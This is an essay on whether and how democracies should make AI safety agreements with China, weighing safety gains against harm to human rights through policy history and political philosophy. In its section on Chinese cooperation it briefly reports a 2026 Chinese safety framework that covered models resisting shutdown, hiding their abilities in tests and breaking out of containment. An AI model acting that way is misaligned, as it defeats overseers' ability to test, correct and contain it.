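Amodei set out the strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*). The physicist Max Tegmark (2024) quotes the main passage in *The Hopium Wars*. Democracies would secure their supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and deny chips and chip-making equipment to their adversaries. They would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. As more of the world joined, the remaining rivals would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracy as dominant as it seemed when the Soviet Union fell.

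In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that AI would remove a limit on repression. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and most people are only willing to be inhumane up to a point. Amodei also expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so the first country to start this process might become impossible to catch. If that country were authoritarian, he thinks the result could be a global dictatorship. He therefore opposes selling China chips, chip-making tools or data centres.

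Anthropic's 2026 paper estimates that tighter export controls and action against distillation could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. In its favourable scenario, democracies use that lead to set the norms for AI and gain leverage over Beijing. In the unfavourable one, China is only a few months behind and uses AI effectively in its army and economy, while its cheap systems spread through poorer countries. Anthropic also argues that a close race would press companies on both sides to release models without proper safety checks.

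None of this rules out agreements with China. Anthropic supports discussions with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks these discussions would go best if the United States had a large lead. Amodei is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but makes an exception for biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". A government could follow his advice on chips and still negotiate with China about biological weapons.

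It is doubtful that a large lead helps negotiations. A government that is far behind may see any limit as an attempt to keep it there, and Chinese officials already complain of a Western "moat". Nuclear history also gives reason for doubt. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The two countries agreed to their first major limits on nuclear arsenals in 1972, when they were close to parity.

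Anthropic would also profit from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason to examine its forecasts closely. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of "unfounded confidence" in its beliefs. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. This objection is unfair to his January essay, which ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most serious threat after the Chinese Communist Party and calls for firm limits on their use of it. But the magazine has a point about the strategy, which relies on these democracies to hold overwhelming military power without abusing it.

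In 2023 Air Street Press, the publication of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, gave three reasons not to invite China to Bletchley. One was that China regulates AI more for political control than for safety, which the later evidence on its binding rules largely supports. It also argued that authoritarian states handle accidents badly because they hide them, citing the suppression of doctors' early warnings about Covid-19 and a four-month cover-up of SARS in 2002. This is a good reason to distrust a Chinese report that nothing has gone wrong in a lab, but also a reason to want inspections or at least a hotline, since without them other countries would find out about accidents even later.

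Another of Air Street's reasons was China's record in international bodies. It argued that China was still breaking many of the promises to open its markets that it made when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. At the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, Huawei promoted an internet protocol that would let network operators read and block traffic. China also made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove they had voted as instructed. But Air Street reports that democracies defeated many of China's efforts, including its attempt to install a former Huawei executive as head of the agency in 2022. They could do so because they were members too. This record supports careful voting rules at least as much as it supports exclusion.

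Air Street's remaining reason was that democracies had not yet agreed on what to govern, whether catastrophic risk, common standards or fair access to AI. It wanted a forum of "like-minded" countries to settle that before admitting an adversary with a clear plan. Yoshua Bengio's later proposal for a network of democratic laboratories also starts with democracies. Starting with them is sensible, but it assumes that they are like-minded, which is harder to believe now that the American president dismisses global regulation altogether.

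### Whether anyone can win the race

Tegmark thinks the coalition strategy would be fatal even to the side that came first. If the West races to build AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, he argues, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects such AI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so the winner would be no better off than the loser, unlike in an ordinary arms race.

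Under his alternative, each country would start by adopting AI safety standards in its own interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft, rather than by negotiating a treaty. Companies could freely sell "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals. More general systems would have to wait until their makers could give a numerical guarantee of safety, like the maximum failure rate for a jet engine. Once the United States and China both had such standards, they would have reason to harmonise them and to press other countries to follow.

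This plan needs less trust than a treaty, since each government is acting first to protect its own people. But it depends on both governments believing that the most advanced AI can't be controlled. A government that thought its own engineers had solved the problem, or suspected the other side of cheating, would be tempted to build it anyway. Tegmark says little about how either government could check on the other.

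Amodei's later essay gives the coalition side's answer. He admits that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states. But he thinks that if democracies stopped, those states would continue, and nobody could enforce a halt. He argues that denying China chips would slow it down for a few years, and democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he argued that if the US and China were evenly matched, almost nothing would prevent both from pushing the technology further.

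This answer is weak because nobody is obliged to use the lead to improve safety. American companies also race against one another, and Amodei concedes that American policymakers have largely rejected even the modest rules Anthropic has proposed. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, which suggests that the United States has given up little of it for the sake of caution. Tegmark's position also has a gap, because no government has yet tested whether China would hold back if the United States did.

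A reader commenting under Tegmark's essay identifies the main disagreement, which is whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks control is nearly hopeless should be ready to make a deal with almost any government, while someone who expects engineers to solve the control problem will care more about who gives the AI its orders.

Some policies make sense on either view. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends extending the American lead, but also building a fully verifiable data centre and funding research on how to check other countries' use of AI. If that research succeeded, Amodei's objection that nobody can enforce a halt would be much weaker.

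### How willing China is to cooperate

Including China would achieve little if it refused to accept limits. MIRI, which has drafted its own treaty, argues that China wants to coordinate, citing thirteen statements and events in a list it updated in October 2026. Judging that evidence requires distinguishing between statements, domestic rules and actions in which the government gives something up.

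Most of the entries on the list are statements rather than actions. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for monitoring and emergency response systems. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Senior officials have repeated this message for three years, so it isn't just one diplomat's view. But four of the thirteen entries concern individual academics, whose fears of extinction are not government policy.

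The official statements may have another explanation. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that China's AI diplomacy helps spread Chinese standards, which raise costs for American companies and make it easier for Chinese ones to export. Both explanations may be true, since a government can fear a technology and still want to sell it.

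Domestic rules are better evidence because companies have to pay to follow them. MIRI's strongest entry comes from the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards. In September 2026 the committee's new safety framework warned that AI's self-improvement was accelerating and might escape human control. It also covered reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities in tests or broke out of containment. These warnings are far more specific than a speech at a summit. But the framework's 2025 edition was not binding, and the government has so far used its power over AI companies mainly to control content.

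A sacrifice by China would be more convincing than either. China could halt a training run, keep a dangerous model's weights private at a commercial loss, or let foreign inspectors into a data centre. MIRI's list contains nothing of this kind. Anthropic observes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves, but the labs may be doing so to make money.

China's record on AI agreements mostly fits the same pattern. It signed the undemanding Bletchley Declaration but stayed out of the 2023 agreement on model testing, the 2026 declaration on military AI and the Council of Europe's convention. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. That pledge is valuable, but it included no way to check compliance, and neither man seems to have given up anything he wanted.

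Some of China's refusals are weak evidence about its willingness, because Britain had not invited it to the session on testing and the Council of Europe wrote its convention without it. The record therefore supports MIRI's claim that China is willing to talk, but it does not show that China would accept a burdensome limit. Other governments can find out by proposing such a limit and offering to accept an equal one.

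### A procedure for deciding

A negotiator can settle the question of inclusion one risk at a time, in four steps.

1. Name the risk precisely. "AI safety" is too broad, but "a downloadable model that helps a novice to make a pathogen" is narrow enough.
2. List the states in which it could originate, including those that only host data centres.
3. Estimate how long those states would remain unable to cause it if the coalition left them out, and compare that with the time needed to prepare a defence.
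4. Go ahead without them if the defence will be ready first. Otherwise include them, at least in an agreement on that one risk.

For the pathogen, the list contains the United States, China and any other country whose companies publish very capable models. On current estimates, exclusion would gain about six to nine months after the first American model reached the dangerous level. Requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders would be a useful defence. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus, and the United States had no federal screening requirement when he wrote. Governments are unlikely to establish screening worldwide in nine months, so an agreement on this risk needs China. Amodei's exception for biological weapons also supports including China.

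Against AI-assisted hacking, democracies have good reason to start by sharing early access and warnings among themselves, because defenders can repair a lot of widely used software in a few months and Anthropic counts the Chinese state among the attackers. Excluding China and Russia from rules on AI in nuclear command would not work, because both already have nuclear weapons.

Loss of control is the hardest case, because nobody knows how long the defence will take. The United States should act first, since its companies will probably reach the dangerous level first. But negotiating a serious agreement could take longer than the American lead lasts, which is a strong reason to start talks with China now. The Gulf monarchies would not need to join as developers, but they would need to join if the agreement relied on counting chips, because some of the chips will be on their territory.

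These answers can change quickly. If Chinese labs find new ways to rent American chips, or the US government decides to sell them more, the estimate in the third step will shrink. A coalition that leaves China out should therefore decide in advance what would make it reconsider, such as a Chinese open-weight model that matches the best American system from six months earlier.

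## Weighing the safety gain against the harm to rights

Even if an agreement on AI needs an authoritarian state's participation, it may do more harm than good. AI safety writers who favour such agreements rarely explain how they weigh safety against rights, but many seem to rely on the same simple calculation, in which a small fall in the chance of an enormous disaster outweighs a more certain harm to people's rights. Spelling out the calculation makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Several philosophers doubt that any such calculation can settle the question.

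### The break-even point

Let d be the fall in the probability of catastrophe if all parties keep the deal, and c the chance that they do keep it. L is the loss from a catastrophe, and H is the expected harm to rights from making the deal. The deal is worth making if

c · d · L > H

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the deal would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point (d = 0.01), and that the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 (L) and the harm to rights is 2 (H), both in the same units. If the parties were certain to keep the deal, its safety gain would be 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The expected gain therefore outweighs the harm if the probability that they keep it (c) is above 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. On these figures, Truss's prediction that China would break its word is a reason to reject the deal only if the chance of China keeping it is below one in five.

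The deal might also make lasting tyranny more likely, perhaps by entrenching one of the governments that sign it. If it raises that probability by 0.005, and the loss from lasting tyranny is 800, the expected harm rises by 4 to a total of 6, so c must be above 0.6. Changing one guess by half a percentage point has tripled how reliable the other side needs to be.

A deal could also make tyranny less likely. If racing without a deal raises the risk of a global dictatorship, as Amodei's fears suggest, a deal that slows the race reduces that risk. Suppose it lowers the probability of tyranny by 0.005 when the parties keep it. The deal is then worth 10 + 4 = 14 if kept, against a harm of 2, so c needs to be above only about 0.14. Two negotiators could therefore disagree only about whether the deal or the race leads to tyranny, and one would need a c of 0.6 while the other needed 0.14, though nobody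 has measured either effect.

The formula also assumes that a broken deal has no effect on safety. But if one side stops training large models while the other secretly continues, catastrophe may become more likely than before. If a broken deal raised the probability of catastrophe by 0.002, the required c in the first example would rise from 0.2 to about 0.33.

Negotiators can lower the required c by delaying their concessions. The first example assumes that all the harm to rights occurs at signing. If half of it occurred only after the other side had complied, for instance because a prestigious state visit or a transfer of technology was withheld until then, c would need to exceed only about 0.11.

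### When the loss is almost unlimited

Some people count in L both those a catastrophe would kill and everyone who might have lived after it, which can make L enormous. If L is 1 million instead of 1,000, the first deal passes as long as the parties have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of keeping it. If the harm to rights were also a thousand times greater, the required c would still be 0.2. This seems to justify helping a government imprison any number of people if its cooperation makes extinction slightly less likely.

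One answer is to keep the arithmetic but apply it to both dangers. A permanent tyranny would also harm every later generation, so anyone who multiplies the loss from catastrophe by a thousand should do the same for tyranny. In the example where the deal makes tyranny likelier, the required c then falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and it stays at about that level however much larger the two losses become. Ordinary harms to rights now barely affect the result, but the danger of entrenching a tyranny still does.

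Another answer is that a large L is no reason to accept an abuse that isn't necessary for the deal. If a government would sign and keep the same limit without receiving surveillance tools, providing them increases H without improving safety. Negotiators should therefore compare a deal with the best alternative they could get, and put more effort into finding that alternative when the stakes are higher.

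When L is 1 million, a change in d of two in a million is enough to outweigh all of H in the first example, even if the parties are certain to keep the deal. Nobody can forecast a treaty's effect that precisely, or even be sure that an effect so small is positive.

These answers still make the decision depend on a calculation. Other critics argue that some deals are wrong even if the safety gain outweighs the harm to rights, but most of these critics were not writing about AI. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) found surprisingly little ethical work on how the world should govern AI. Most of the work they found judged rules by their results rather than by how they were made.

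### Compromises that are wrong in themselves

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks that compromise is usually honourable, and that peace may even take priority over justice. But *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (Margalit 2006) makes an exception for what he calls rotten compromises, which are agreements that establish or maintain a political order with systematic cruelty and humiliation as permanent features. The victims usually have no part in the agreement. By humiliation, Margalit means treating people as if they were not human. He considers such an order worse than an ordinary evil because morality depends on the idea that all people share a common humanity.

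An agreement can be rotten because of who signs it. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France agreed that Hitler could take the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many Germans lived. Margalit thinks this agreement was rotten because Hitler's movement rejected the idea of a shared humanity altogether, not because of the terms. If a respectable German democrat had asked for the same territory in the name of self-determination, he argues, that would have been a moral argument, though perhaps a flawed one. Margalit treats Britain's misplaced trust in Hitler's promises separately, as "an empirical blunder, not a moral sin". Similarly, a negotiator who overestimates c has made a bad forecast, but not necessarily a rotten compromise.

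The terms of an agreement can also make it rotten. Margalit's test case is the American constitution, which allowed the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to hand over people who had escaped from slavery. His verdict depends on whether the framers could believe in good faith that the union would help to end slavery within one generation. He sets that limit because he rejects the idea of a "desert generation", named after the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the Promised Land. He argues that nobody may sacrifice the lives of one generation to build a better future for later ones. This objection applies directly to any argument for an agreement in which L consists mostly of people not yet born.

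James Madison, one of the framers, defended the 1808 clause on the grounds that the previous arrangement had allowed the slave trade to continue forever. Margalit replies that being better than the alternative is not enough if the cruelty will last a generation. But he says a government may accept a rotten compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation.

This exception is the weakest part of his account. It brings back a calculation, although one that counts only cruelty and humiliation. Commonweal, an American magazine, finds a similar ambiguity in his later book on the subject, which treats compromise with Stalin as more acceptable than compromise with Hitler. The exception also fits AI badly. An AI system that escaped control might kill millions of people without anyone being cruel to them. On a strict reading, a government could not accept a rotten compromise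 even to prevent those deaths, and few people would believe that. But if Margalit extended the exception to all mass deaths, a large enough L could again justify almost anything.

### Which governments are acceptable partners

Margalit's judgement about Munich depends on an extreme case, and most repressive governments are not Hitler's. The American philosopher John Rawls offers a finer classification. Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, distinguishes five kinds of society:

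- Liberal peoples are constitutional democracies.
- Decent peoples are not liberal, but they are peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult their members. Rawls invents a Muslim country called Kazanistan, whose government has to answer objections to its policies.
- Benevolent absolutisms respect human rights but give people no meaningful say in politics.
- Burdened societies have histories or economic conditions that make decent government very difficult.
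- Outlaw states refuse to follow reasonable rules between peoples. A state that threatens none of its neighbours is still an outlaw if its policy is to violate the human rights of a minority.

Rawls thinks liberal peoples should accept decent peoples as equal members of international society. Outlaw states have no claim to equal membership, and other states may refuse to admit them to beneficial forms of cooperation. Rawls treats that choice as mainly a political judgement about the likely consequences, so his theory doesn't forbid an AI agreement with an outlaw state.

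Rawls's short list of human rights includes freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience and the security of ethnic groups from mass murder. He suggests that Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could count as human rights proper. That range excludes Articles 19 and 20, on free expression and peaceful assembly, so censorship alone would not make a state an outlaw, though it would be hard to reconcile with the consultation he expects of a decent people. Jailing critics without a fair trial would violate rights on his list.

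Rawls also writes that governments at war must keep cost-benefit analysis within moral rules, and he condemns the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a very grave wrong. The same principle would forbid a democracy from joining in persecution for a small gain in AI safety. But Rawls allows an exception for a "supreme emergency". Someone who expects AI to escape control within a few years will argue that the exception applies, so it could cover the cases in which people most need the rule.

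The political philosopher Kok-Chor Tan objects that Rawls is too generous to decent peoples. In *International Toleration*, Tan (2005) points out that tolerating a government in Rawls's sense means leaving it alone, recognising it as legitimate and giving up principled criticism of it. He argues that liberals who do this condone limits on individual freedom. Tan would withhold this recognition without making it easier to justify an invasion.

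His distinction is useful to negotiators, because a democracy can sign a technical agreement with a government and still condemn how it treats its people. Tan's examples also show that the classification is hard to apply. He says that no real country fits the ideal exactly, but suggests that the constitutions of Singapore, Jordan, Kuwait and "possibly Saudi Arabia" come close. Anyone who judged Saudi Arabia by how it treats its critics, rather than by its constitution, would probably disagree.

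### How much a deal contributes to repression

A negotiator who decides to deal with a repressive government still needs to know how much the deal would help that government do wrong. Chiara Lepora, an Italian doctor with the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, faced a similar problem in a war zone when a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms while committing rape. She said yes, and wondered afterwards whether this made her complicit. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), she and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that complicity is always wrong in itself but may still be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve a greater good.

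The book *On complicity and compromise* defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must help cause the wrong, or at least be capable of doing so. A later summary with the same title distinguishes complicity from two other kinds of involvement. People who commit a wrong together are all principals and share full responsibility, while someone whose involvement has no causal effect is not complicit.

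Complicity comes in degrees. In a review of the book, Hugo Slim (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, lists some of the factors, including how essential the contribution is, how close it is to the wrong and whether anyone can reverse it. Lepora and Goodin even give a formula for blame, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

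Responsibility depends partly on whether people act voluntarily and know what they are contributing to. Bank tellers who hand over money under threat are not responsible in this sense, so they are complicit but not to blame. Under the formula, someone can also be to blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. For example, a government that knowingly supplies a secret police force is to blame even if it deplores what the police do.

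As Slim notes, some readers will find this approach too consequentialist, in that it makes right and wrong depend too much on results. The objection is serious here because, if a great enough good can justify any degree of complicity, an enormous L could justify all of it. The requirement that complicity be the only way to achieve the greater good gives some protection, since negotiators would have to show that they had no less complicit alternative. Lepora and Goodin also want people to recognise that they have "a case to answer" before they get used to their part in the wrong. A negotiating team could apply this by recording its reasons for each concession before making it.

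### When an institution has the right to rule

A standing AI regulator would need more than the approval of the governments that created it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue that the consent of states is not enough to make a global institution legitimate, meaning that it has the right to make rules that others should respect even if they dislike a particular rule. Governments that violate their citizens' rights are illegitimate themselves, so their consent cannot make an institution legitimate. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto.

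Buchanan and Keohane instead presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it. It should also meet three other conditions:

1. It must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
2. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better.
3. It must follow its own procedures and pursue its declared goals.

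Outsiders need enough information to check all this and to challenge the institution's purpose. An institution may fail one or two of the three conditions if no workable alternative exists, having no institution would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to improve. This exception is stricter than requiring only a large L, because the institution must also be able to correct its faults.

Authoritarian members do not automatically make an institution illegitimate on this account, but members can damage its purpose, as they did at the UN Commission on Human Rights, which Libya chaired in 2003. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty to do something just because it could usefully do it. An AI safety body would not be illegitimate just for failing to free political prisoners, but it would violate the first condition if it persistently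 helped a government torture them.

Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, objects to Buchanan and Keohane's account that requiring the consent of all states can protect small countries from powerful ones. He adds that they give legitimate governments little guidance on dealing with illegitimate ones, which such governments often have to do. His most damaging objection is that they never specify whose benefits count. An institution to prevent irregular migration, he writes, might help the governments of the countries that migrants leave and enter while harming the migrants. An AI regulator could similarly benefit all its member governments while harming those governments' critics. The first condition protects those critics from torture, but the undisputed rights that Buchanan and Keohane list include only physical security, subsistence and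 a basic form of liberty, and leave out privacy and free expression.

Karlsson Schaffer also argues that they mistake political disagreement for a lack of knowledge. Even if members knew more about what an AI regulator was doing, they might still disagree about whether it should do it.

### Three possible deals

These arguments lead to different conclusions for different deals. The three compared below are a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a joint limit on training large models, and the same limit with surveillance tools offered as an inducement. The numbers are again invented, and they leave out any effect on the chance of lasting tyranny.

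| Deal | d | H | c must exceed, if L = 1,000 | c must exceed, if L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Joint training limit | 0.01 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Training limit plus surveillance tools | 0.01 | 12 | 1.2 (impossible) | 0.12 |

**The hotline** is the easiest to defend. It might give a repressive government a little standing, but it doesn't help maintain an order based on cruelty, so Margalit would call it a rotten compromise only if the partner were as extreme as Hitler. Rawls would leave it to political judgement, and its likely consequences are good. A warning about an escaped model contributes nothing to repression, so it isn't complicity by Lepora and Goodin's definition. A hotline is also close to the simple coordination that Buchanan and Keohane compare to the rule of the road, where questions of legitimacy don't arise.

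The definition of an incident could change this. China defines AI safety more broadly, so its officials might want to report a chatbot that had helped organise a protest. If another government passed on information about the users, it could contribute directly to their arrest. The agreement should therefore define incidents narrowly, for example as loss of control, serious accidents and help with weapons of mass destruction.

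**The training limit** needs more justification. An authoritarian government could use it as a reason to close independent AI companies, and signing it with democracies might raise that government's standing. Still, the limit would contribute only slightly and indirectly to repression, and the parties could reduce that contribution further by making the limit expire unless they renewed it. Lepora and Goodin would probably say that the democracies needed to justify their involvement, but could do so. Margalit would not object to the terms if negotiators believed in good faith that the limit did not help keep a cruel system in place.

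A training limit that exempted models for the police and intelligence services would let a repressive government keep its most dangerous uses of AI while restricting everyone else. If a permanent body enforced the limit, Buchanan and Keohane would also want democracies to keep consenting to that body and outsiders to be able to check its work. A limit that met these conditions would be permissible on all four accounts but might still be unwise, depending on how likely the other side is to comply and whether the deal or the race is more likely to lead to tyranny.

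A deal that includes the surveillance tools fails when L is 1,000, because c would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. When L is 10,000, the deal passes if c is above 0.12. But it should be compared with the same limit without the tools. The tools add 10 to the harm, so they are worth including only if they raise the chance of compliance by more than 10 percentage points. If the government would comply just as reliably without them, they cannot be justified however large L is.

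The philosophical objections are stronger still. If the government's cruelty is systematic and the tools would help to maintain it, the compromise is rotten in Margalit's sense. The good parts of the agreement would not make up for this, because he thinks one rotten clause spoils the whole, like "a cockroach in the soup" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise*). Lepora and Goodin would consider the supplier seriously complicit, since it would know what the tools were for and could not easily take them back. Under Buchanan and Keohane's first condition, an institution would lose its claim to legitimacy if it kept supplying tools that police used to find people to torture.

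Supporters could still appeal to the exceptions, such as Rawls's supreme emergency or Lepora and Goodin's greater good. They would have to show that a catastrophe was close, that the limit would make it much less likely, and that the government would not join in exchange for anything else. The last would be especially hard to show, because a government that feared the catastrophe would have its own reason to join, and negotiators could instead offer money or medical technology to one that did not.

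## Deciding whether human rights belong in the agreement

Governments that decide to sign an agreement on a hotline or a training limit still have to settle what it should say about human rights. They can say nothing about rights, or pursue them separately through another treaty or other talks. They can also write a short clause with minimum protections into the safety agreement, or make some of its benefits depend on how the other government treats its people.

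### Saying nothing: the American-Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China said nothing. None of the terms on AI that the two governments announced in 2026 mentions human rights.

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year of farm purchases and shared goals on Iran and North Korea among the results. The list mentions neither AI nor human rights, so it omits any guardrails on AI that the leaders may have promised each other. The two sides also created a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". According to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, that phrase seemed to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room". Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, writing that the visit had helped make the two countries'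 dialogue on AI more pragmatic.

The US and China held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks in New York in September 2026, a few days before Xi Jinping's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue on 24 September. The ministry's spokesperson said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the two sides. The officials handling AI were therefore ones whose main business was tariffs.

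At the end of Xi's visit, each government published its own list of results. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology AI. Its eight items also cover Iran, drugs, tariffs and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo, but not human rights.

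Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

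According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. In the Chinese account of that meeting, held on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions or human rights.

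The account of the pledge on military AI comes from Bessent, who described it in more than one way to the broadcaster CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker, because it would allow an AI system to choose targets within an operation that a human had launched. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

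Supporters of leaving human rights out can point out that the two governments had an incident channel about four months after a summit whose published results did not mention AI. A demand to release prisoners might have prevented that. It would also have given hardliners in Beijing a reason to call AI safety a Western pretext, which they were already inclined to do. Chinese state-backed media had dismissed warnings from Anthropic's chief executive as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

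But there is no public sign that the Americans proposed language on rights and the Chinese refused it, so the record does not show that the channel depended on leaving rights out. Leaving them out also did not produce a strong agreement. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but would not take "aggressive action together" because they valued AI too much as a means of competing.

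Leaving human rights out of the agreement also creates a risk specific to this channel. During the September summit, Xi proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". If Beijing counted a chatbot's help with a protest as malicious use and asked for the users' names, an American official who wanted to refuse would have nothing in the published terms to cite. Nobody has reported such a request, and the channel is only weeks old.

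### A separate track: the Council of Europe's convention

A government that leaves rights out of a safety agreement can work on them elsewhere. For AI, the most developed alternative is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council, which has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union, opened this treaty for signature in September 2024.

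The convention requires its parties to make sure that the use of AI by public authorities is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design until its retirement. They must uphold seven principles:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
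- reliability
- safe innovation.

Parties must also give people a way to complain when an AI system has seriously affected their rights, along with enough information to contest the decision. They must assess risks before and during a system's use, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Within two years of joining, each party must report to a conference of all the parties on its performance. The convention has no court of its own, and the parties are to settle disputes by negotiation.

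The duties are looser for private companies. Each party can either apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. This flexibility made the treaty easier to accept for governments that did not want to regulate their AI industry, but it also means two parties can treat the same company very differently.

The national security exemption matters more for repression. A party need not apply the convention to AI that protects its national security interests, as long as it respects other applicable human rights law and its own democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention altogether. China describes its mass surveillance of Uyghurs as counter-terrorism, so even if it had joined, it could have claimed the exemption for the practice that worries critics most. The requirement to respect other human rights law would have been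 a weak safeguard, because China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights. Democracies benefit from the same exemption, for instance when their intelligence agencies use AI to search intercepted messages.

Ten signatories came forward on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025. A signature does not make a state a party, however. That takes ratification, and the convention needed five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, before it could take effect. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and its successor's hostility to global AI governance makes American ratification unlikely for now. China took no part in the drafting and has not signed. (Under the convention's admission rule, it could not now join without the existing parties'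 consent.)

The convention can raise standards among governments that already accept the principle, and it gives their courts and campaigners something to cite, but it does not apply to the Chinese police. Direct talks on human rights, the other form of separate track, at least raise the subject with the responsible government. The European Union has held a human rights dialogue with China since 1995, and human rights groups have repeatedly asked it to suspend the meetings because they see so few results. Governments can end up using such a dialogue to keep complaints from disrupting other business.

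Separate talks did better in the last years of the Cold War. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, raised both human rights and arms control in his meetings with Soviet ministers, including the cases of individual prisoners and would-be emigrants. Progress on one subject did not formally depend on progress on the other. In 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range nuclear missiles and required strict inspections. In the same period, the Soviet Union released many political prisoners and let far more Jews leave. Mikhail Gorbachev had his own reasons for these reforms, so they were not all Shultz's doing. But Shultz's persistence on rights did not prevent the treaty, which counts against the fear that merely raising rights will wreck a safety deal.

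### A minimum clause: the Helsinki Final Act

The best-known agreement to combine security with human rights is the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975. They included the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe. The Soviet government wanted the West to accept the borders it had established in eastern Europe after the Second World War. It got a promise that no state would violate another's frontiers. In return it accepted a principle on respect for human rights, and a chapter on practical matters such as family visits, marriages between citizens of different countries and working conditions for journalists.

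The Final Act was not legally binding, and many people in the West thought that the Soviet Union had gained more from it than they had. The principle on non-intervention in internal affairs seemed to cancel the one on human rights, and Soviet officials used it to reject other governments' complaints about human rights.

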